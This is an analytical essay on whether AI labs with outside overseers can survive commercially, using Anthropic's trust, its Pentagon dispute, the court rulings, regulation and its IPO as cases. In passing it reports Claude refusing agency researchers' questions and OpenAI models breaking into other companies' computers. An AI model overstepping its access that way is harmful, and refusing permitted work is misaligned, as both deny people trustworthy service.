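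Growing large may in turn damage the identity the niche depends on. In UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*, Swaminathan calls growth "a self-defeating exercise" for a brewer whose success rests on its identity, and warns that firms stuck between the giants and the specialists are in danger. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

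Fast change is another difficulty for a lab that relies on one kind of customer, which could lose them all to a single better model. Population ecologists have suggested that specialists do better in stable conditions and generalists in unstable ones, an idea behind *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations* (Freeman and Hannan, 1983).

### Whether people believe it

Staff and customers respond to the check they think a lab has, which may differ from the one it actually has. Suppose the invented lab's niche would add $6 billion a year if all staff and customers believed its overseers could stop a dangerous release, and proportionally less if fewer did. The handicap remains $4.8 billion, because the delays cost the same whatever people believe. The lab then breaks even only if at least 80% of staff and customers believe the overseers have this power.

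A lab whose overseers never refuse anything would do even better, since it could collect the $6 billion without any handicap. Unless outsiders can tell that its check is idle, competition for staff and customers favors this lab over one with a working check.

Employees are better placed than customers to notice the difference, because they see which releases management delays and why. Some have already lost confidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside its offices on the day it listed its shares. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now helps set safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". A reporter sought out these critics, and their number and their influence on recruits are unknown. Zeki compiled its data in August,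 too early to show any effect of Coxon's resignation on hiring.

Customers may be slower to notice but have more to lose from a mistake. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that safety is central to Anthropic's brand and an accident could damage businesses' trust. A lab that sells itself on safety may therefore lose more customers after an accident than a rival that never made the claim. That risk gives its managers a commercial reason to be careful, but also to keep quiet about near misses.

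When Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and not to bend to business pressure (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that its precautions could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors. Employees will be able to judge whether he keeps this promise the next time a rival is ahead and Anthropic's model is not ready.

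## Government as a buyer that can favour or punish checked labs

A business customer that dislikes Anthropic's rules can buy from another lab, but a government can also try to make other companies switch too. Governments buy AI for sensitive work, and they decide who may handle secrets and which models a lab may export. A government that valued outside control could therefore give a checked lab a better niche than any private customer could.

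### Why a government might want overseers

Suppose a country's tax offices depend on a model from a founder-controlled lab. If the founder quarrels with a minister, he can refuse to supply the next version, and nobody in the company can stop him. At a checked lab, the overseers could replace him. A government may also fear the power one person would gain from controlling the most capable models, even if it buys nothing from him.

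Anthropic had won a good deal of official trust by 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and that the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's contracts restricted some military uses throughout this period, so a checked lab that sets limits can get sensitive government work, though nobody has shown that official trust helped Anthropic get it.

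### Why it might want a supplier that does not refuse

Overseers who can stop a chief executive from harming a customer can use the same power to block work the customer wants. Anthropic's trustees, for instance, might object to a lawful military operation that the chief executive would support. A defence ministry could see the trustees as another party, besides the chief executive, that might refuse its requests.

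The ministry also has other protections against a wayward founder. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down the copy it has delivered. A founder in the same position could withhold future models but not disable the current one. A buyer with these protections needs a trust less, and may worry more about contract restrictions or a model that declines a task.

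### The dispute over two restrictions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on Claude's use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that kill without a human decision).

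Both limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

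Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that this ban would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive, if anyone had applied it literally.

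The formal designation in early March was narrower. Anthropic told customers it covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The government was still interested in working with the company. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

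### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined in April to suspend the other designation. The court described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation in September.

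| | California | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is malice necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

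The two rulings can both stand on the statutes, because the definitions differ. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive, although both considered the same events.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Washington majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, but the majority still thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute required malicious intent.

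The majority's reading is bad for checked labs. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. If good intentions are no defence, a restriction that trustees impose for the sake of humanity could count as a supply chain risk. However, every lab carries the risk of an unpredictable model. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

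In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

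The Washington designation remains in force for now. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that contractors must remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. The day after Anthropic's listing, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or anything else Anthropic refuses to allow (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

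### The commercial effect

Anthropic quickly lost much of its Pentagon business. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers' models, according to Fortune (2026). But Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's revenue.

The threat to Anthropic's other business was larger. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about dealing with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

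A $3 billion loss would be about 6% of this year's revenue, assuming that the fourth quarter only matches the third. That is about what a two-week delay would cost the company at its recent growth rate. Anthropic gave its estimate to win a lawsuit, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen, but Lin pointed out that her injunction had been protecting the company. Its growth since March therefore cannot show what the full measures would have done.

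A government can also harm a lab by withdrawing permission to sell its products. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. Whether or not the Pentagon dispute influenced the decision to impose them, they interrupted sales to customers with no connection to the government.

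### How the Pentagon treated OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a staff memo published by The Information, Amodei reportedly dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, so his description is weak evidence about what OpenAI conceded. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

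There is less evidence about xAI, and the details of its terms are not established. Hegseth ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so any new xAI contract should contain one. He also told Anthropic that many other suppliers, presumably including xAI, had never raised the concerns Anthropic had.

The Pentagon does not seem to have been choosing between organizational forms. Anthropic and OpenAI are both checked labs, and the Pentagon banned Anthropic on the same day that OpenAI announced a deal. When Hegseth complained about "unelected tech executives", he was objecting to any private company having a veto over the military. He did not ask for a supplier whose executives somebody could overrule.

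### Did the trust matter?

Management appears to have made Anthropic's decision. Amodei negotiated with Michael by email, attended the meeting with Hegseth and announced the refusal himself. There is no public evidence that the trustees or the board took part. The trust's appointees were still a minority of the board in February, so they could not have outvoted the other directors if management had wanted to give in.

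In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), corporate governance scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg nevertheless argue that company design helps explain why the labs behaved differently. They call Anthropic a "socially oriented for-profit" because its business is itself supposed to serve the mission. They call OpenAI an "income-generating for-profit" because, since its 2025 restructuring, it can earn money for a foundation that spends it on good causes.

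OpenAI's directors can therefore defend a Pentagon contract as a source of money for medical research. Anthropic's trust gains nothing from such a sale, so the company's directors have to argue that the contract itself is consistent with developing AI safely. Eldar and Ørberg think this makes Anthropic more faithful to its mission but less flexible, which could cost it revenue as government demand grows.

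The difference in incentives is real, and it could affect decisions even if the trustees said nothing, because managers may know which contracts they can defend. Anthropic told the Pentagon that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But the same founders set up the trust and kept the two restrictions, so their convictions could explain both. And OpenAI's directors could use the medical-research defence only if they treated the contract as a commercial matter rather than one of safety or security.

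A founder-controlled lab with the same convictions could also have refused the Pentagon. Refusing might have been easier for such a lab, because no overseer could have replaced the founder to save the contract. The dispute is good evidence that a government will punish a lab for refusing, but weak evidence about how it treats labs with trusts.

### Rules for every lab and rules for some

Fama and Jensen limited their claim about survival to conditions "absent fiat", and a government can change those conditions by making rules. In the earlier example of labs growing tenfold a year, two weeks of extra tests kept a checked lab about 8% smaller than its rival. If a law makes every lab run the same tests, the checked lab loses this handicap, even though its tests take just as long. If the law instead requires two more weeks of tests from the checked lab alone, that lab ends up 16% smaller than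 its rival.

Rules that cover only some labs are common. For example, the conditions that two attorneys general imposed on OpenAI do not bind its competitors. A rule can also apply to every lab but burden only a few. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause was the same for all suppliers, but it burdened only labs that had restrictions to give up. A rule that applies to every lab removes a checked lab's disadvantage only if it makes rivals accept the burdens that the lab already bears.

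All five main labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX) signed the White House accord of September 2026, as did Nvidia. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the timetable they agreed in December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and should announce a process for ensuring that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

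No court can enforce the accord. NDTV Profit reported in September that it was voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". A lab that keeps all its promises could therefore bear costs that another signatory avoids by doing the minimum. If trustees make a checked lab take its promises more seriously, the accord could add to the lab's disadvantage instead of removing it.

Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, which is a stronger tool than a voluntary promise because the labs it covers must obey it. Its practical force depends on the penalties and on the state's willingness to pursue them. Its effect on the competitive handicap of checked labs depends mainly on which labs it covers. A checked lab that already pays for outside audits loses nothing relative to its rivals if the law applies to every frontier lab, but any labs left out gain an advantage.

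Audits and board committees do not make a founder-controlled lab a checked one, because the founder can still replace the directors. Rules that apply to all labs may make a check less of a burden without leading more labs to adopt one. They may also reassure a government enough that it stops caring whether a supplier has a trust.

### A niche that one buyer can withdraw

The same administration gave Anthropic a $200 million agreement in July 2025 and imposed a government-wide ban on it seven months later, with the same two restrictions in place both times. Lin's ruling protected the company from much of the punishment but could not restore the lost business, because she accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. Even if Anthropic won completely in Washington, the Pentagon could still buy from OpenAI.

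The possible losses are also much larger than the gains. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so a loss of $3 billion would equal at least 30 years of its value. Suppose that a checked lab earns $0.5 billion a year from government work, but that each year there is a 10% chance of a political quarrel that costs it that income and another $6 billion. On average, the lab would lose $150 million a year by having the government as a customer. Refusing the work would not remove all the risk, because a government can still restrict the exports of a lab that sells it nothing.

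Government agencies can disagree about a lab, which may limit these risks. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other agencies wanted Mythos because it was good at finding security flaws, so a lab with an exceptional product may keep some government customers during a dispute. But agencies that buy for this reason are paying for the model's abilities, not for trust in the lab, and would presumably buy an equally good model from a founder-controlled lab.

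Government sales are therefore a poor basis for a checked lab's survival. They are less than 1% of revenue, far below the 8% in extra sales that the invented lab needed to offset its delays. A later administration may fear powerful founders more than uncooperative suppliers, and a trust could then help a lab win contracts. But a lab that has to commit money to computing power years in advance cannot rely on this preference emerging or outlasting the next election.

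## What investors accepted when Anthropic went public

Investors have more influence than governments over which frontier labs survive, because a lab can spend more than it earns for years. Anthropic had revenue of about $5 billion and operating losses of about $11 billion across 2024 and 2025, according to figures Financial Express took from Anthropic's prospectus. By Alchian's test of realized profit, it would have failed in both years if investors had not covered the losses.

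If investors had refused to fund labs with outside overseers, those labs would have closed before staff or customers could show whether they valued the oversight. Milder reluctance would only have made capital more expensive. An exceptional lab can bear that cost because, in Dutta and Radner's model, it can pay investors the going rate and still give up some profit. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 tested how reluctant public investors were, because the prospectus described the trust's powers and warned that the mission might reduce returns.

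### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, which separate votes from profits almost completely.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
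| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few special matters | No |

Anthropic offered investors only Class A shares. Protos reports that the company warned buyers they cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the arrangement with that of the New York Times. The newspaper is the closest precedent for the trust, because its controlling family elects most of the directors through a separate class of shares. But the family's shares also earn dividends, unlike the trust's stock.

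According to thezvi, the Class F share carries 50.1% of the general votes no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Founders whose power comes from owning shares with extra votes usually lose some of it as they sell shares, but Anthropic's founders keep their majority as long as enough of them stay.

The founders' stake in the company is much smaller than their voting power. The revised prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven of them, including some options and unvested awards (Financial Express gives the figure for each founder). At the offer price, those shares were worth about $141 billion, or roughly 9% of the company. The Straits Times reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If they keep that pledge, they will personally bear less than 2% of the company's gains and losses.

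Fama and Jensen would find this worrying, because they expected people who dominate a firm's decisions to bear most of the consequences. It may be an advantage for a lab with a mission, because founders who give away most of their shares have less to gain from a dangerous release, though they would still have about $4 billion each.

### How secure is the trust's majority?

The trust elects four of the seven directors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) quotes Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, who says that a committee controlled by the founders can help to overrule one of those four appointments. The founders would need somebody else to agree. If they succeeded, the trust and the founders' votes would each decide three seats, and the seventh director could settle any disagreement between the two groups.

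The trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, but the trust lost that majority in May when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. By 7 October the trust had not replaced him, according to loops, which left six directors, three of them chosen by the trust. Under the rules at the time, Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the trust's directors could not block a plan that he and the other two supported. They also could not have dismissed him by themselves. Even if a vote on his own job counted as a conflict and he could not break the tie, three votes out of six are not a majority.

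The founders also have some say over board candidates, since Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both, as well as the lead independent director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

### How the trust changed after 2023

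In late 2023 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors and expected to elect three later. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that even then the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Sam Altman, and Anthropic's investors and clients wanted to know whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them that it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

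Anthropic reassured investors partly by emphasizing the limits on its overseers' power. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim. She still thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic.

The trust now has four of seven board seats, far more than it had in 2023 but slightly less than the three-fifths it was promised. It is also better protected against outside investors, who no longer have their own director. Google and Amazon cannot vote their Class N shares, although Anthropic still depends on both for computing power.

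The trust's position against the founders has weakened. Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation did not let other stockholders override the trust, and nobody could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares without its consent. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, but loops inferred that it must contain the power to dissolve the trust, and that using this power would presumably take a large majority of stockholders. On thezvi's reading of the new rules, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

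That change takes power away from outside investors, who would have the clearest financial reason to abolish the trust. But the trust is supposed to restrain the founders, and the change makes them half of the coalition that can defeat it.

Fried describes the trust as "watered down", which seems right compared with the design Anthropic promised in 2023. But the present trust is stronger than the one that actually existed then, which had one director in five.

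The trust may become stronger again after the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, the Class F share and the employees' Class E shares will end. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats up for election each year, which would slow down a hostile buyer. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he thinks this will happen well after the time when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If he is right, the trust will be weakest in the years when the company makes its most dangerous decisions.

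He also doubts that the trustees would use their power mainly for safety, because he considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members in 2023 included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

### An operating profit and an $80 billion loss

Buyers of Anthropic's shares had to weigh a pre-tax loss of about $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 against an adjusted operating profit of about $1.9 billion, or 11% of revenue, in the third quarter.

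Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, those shares are worth $3 billion. The company now owes something worth $2 billion more, and accountants record the increase as a loss, although no cash has left the company.

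Changes of this kind in the value of Anthropic's notes and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of the first-half loss. The operating loss was $693 million, and other non-operating items made up the remaining $7.6 billion or so. The loss on paper was this large mostly because investors had come to value Anthropic more highly.

The adjusted profit also calls for caution, because it covers a different period from the loss and adjusted figures commonly leave out real costs, such as pay in shares. Anthropic's cash position is a better sign of its health. By the end of June, it had used only $9.4 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, and it held the other $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It was therefore not selling shares to avoid running out of money.

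Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. thezvi puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the smaller figure averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion over the 12 months to September.

Contracts like these make it more expensive for a lab when its overseers refuse a release. The hypothetical lab in the earlier example saved about $1.9 billion on computing when delays cut its sales. A lab that has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them would save almost nothing, unless it could use the idle chips for valuable research.

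### The price

Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. Strong demand let it charge $83, which valued the company at nearly $1.5 trillion. The sale raised about $81 billion, although some of that may have gone to existing stockholders, who planned to sell shares alongside the company. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. At the closing price Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion.

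Investors could see that they would not control the company and that its directors might put the mission ahead of profit, yet they wanted more shares than were available at $83. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the selection argument, in which capital markets refuse to fund a checked lab at all.

Investors have also bought shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI and left power concentrated with Elon Musk when it listed in June 2026. Demand for its shares is weak evidence of what investors think of outside control, because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Some of the demand for Anthropic's and SpaceX's shares may also have been unrelated to governance, since index funds buy the companies in an index however those companies are run. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) pointed out that SpaceX's listing would let investors see new rules for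 entry to stock indexes in action.

OpenAI would have made a better comparison, since it is a checked lab in the same business. In June, Axios expected OpenAI's filing to be public by the time Anthropic set its price, letting investors compare the two. OpenAI has since put off its listing until 2027. The delay is weak evidence that public investors dislike control by a charity, because companies postpone share sales for many reasons and OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' computers that summer.

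Investors who bought Anthropic's shares accepted founder control as well as the trust. They may have accepted the trust because seven founders with a strong commercial record could help to overrule it, or accepted the founders' power because the trust oversaw them. Some may have disliked both and bought the shares for the revenue growth. The sale shows that investors will pay for a lab with both founder control and a trust, but not that they would pay as much for one whose overseers could overrule the founders and employees even when they act together.

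### Is there a governance discount?

A governance discount is the amount by which a company's rules lower its share price. Measuring it for Anthropic's trust would require the share price of an identical company without the trust, which doesn't exist. Some companies have both voting and non-voting shares on the market, and the gap between the two prices gives an estimate of what a vote is worth. Anthropic has only one class on the market, so this method can't be used, and it would measure the value of votes rather than the effect of the trust.

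The first day's trading cannot settle the matter either. Anthropic's rules did not change that day, yet its price fell by 13% between the opening and the close. Movements of that size could easily hide a discount of 5% or 10%.

Before the sale, professional commentators leaned towards expecting some discount. Axios suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to value the shares lower, and called it a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That contrast is doubtful, since OpenAI's company is also a public benefit corporation and has a charity above it. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the filing and thought the details could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard and mostly below the existing score. Two of the open questions were whether the Amodeis would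 get founder control and whether the trust would keep its status. PitchBook evidently thought governance mattered to investors, but its score doesn't measure how much less they would pay.

Other evidence suggests that buyers hardly thought about governance. The Irish Times reported that a former Anthropic employee said investors had asked little about it. This is one person's experience, but it is a striking change from November 2023, when the crisis at OpenAI led investors to question Anthropic's general counsel all weekend. Investors may ignore overseers while a company is growing and start to worry only when a board somewhere uses its power. If so, a discount could appear suddenly after a refusal or a failed dismissal, when a lab most needs its investors' patience.

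Even a substantial discount would do little to stop a lab from raising money. If the trust makes Anthropic worth 10% less, $1.5 trillion instead of $1.67 trillion, the company has to sell 5.4% of itself instead of 4.9% to raise $81 billion.

Amoral drift would be the greater danger, and the pressure for it would come from insiders rather than a bidder. Existing stockholders would together lose about $167 billion on paper, and employees' options and awards alone would be worth over $25 billion less.

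### What a small discount would mean

Any discount that the trust causes in Anthropic's share price depends on how likely investors think a refusal by the trust's directors is, and on how much a refusal would cost. Suppose one major refusal would reduce the company's value by 20%. If investors see a one in 20 chance that the directors will ever refuse, the discount is 1%. If they see an even chance, it is 10%. If a later study found a discount of only 1%, it could therefore mean that investors do not expect the trust to do anything, rather than that oversight is cheap.

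In thezvi's view, Anthropic presented itself in its filing as much like a normal business as it could and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its AI research. Directors who halted that work for safety reasons would be stopping something the company had described as necessary to its success.

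A trust could also raise the share price if investors thought it would prevent an expensive accident. That benefit might cancel the cost of refusals, so the price would show no discount even though the trustees were active. Only a sudden change in the trust's powers, with no other news that day, would give a reasonably clean measurement of its effect on the price. If a court limited the trust's rights and the shares rose by 3% that day, the rise would be a rough estimate of what investors thought those rights cost them, net of any benefit.

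### No known refusal

Neither the trust nor its directors are known to have blocked a decision that management wanted, but a refusal could have stayed private. Ellen Aprill, a retired tax law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), notes that companies do not have to publish much about how they are governed.

The board may not even have the last word on a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, takes the filing to show who can pause a release. But Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such questions. Without one, the trust's directors might have to act after a release instead of before it, or threaten to replace the chief executive over a single model. Frazier calls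 the trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve on it.

Sharma advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic could face that situation soon. As a listed company, it must publish results every quarter, so the cost of a long delay will be visible within months. If Anthropic announces the delay, its employees will see the value of their shares change the same day.
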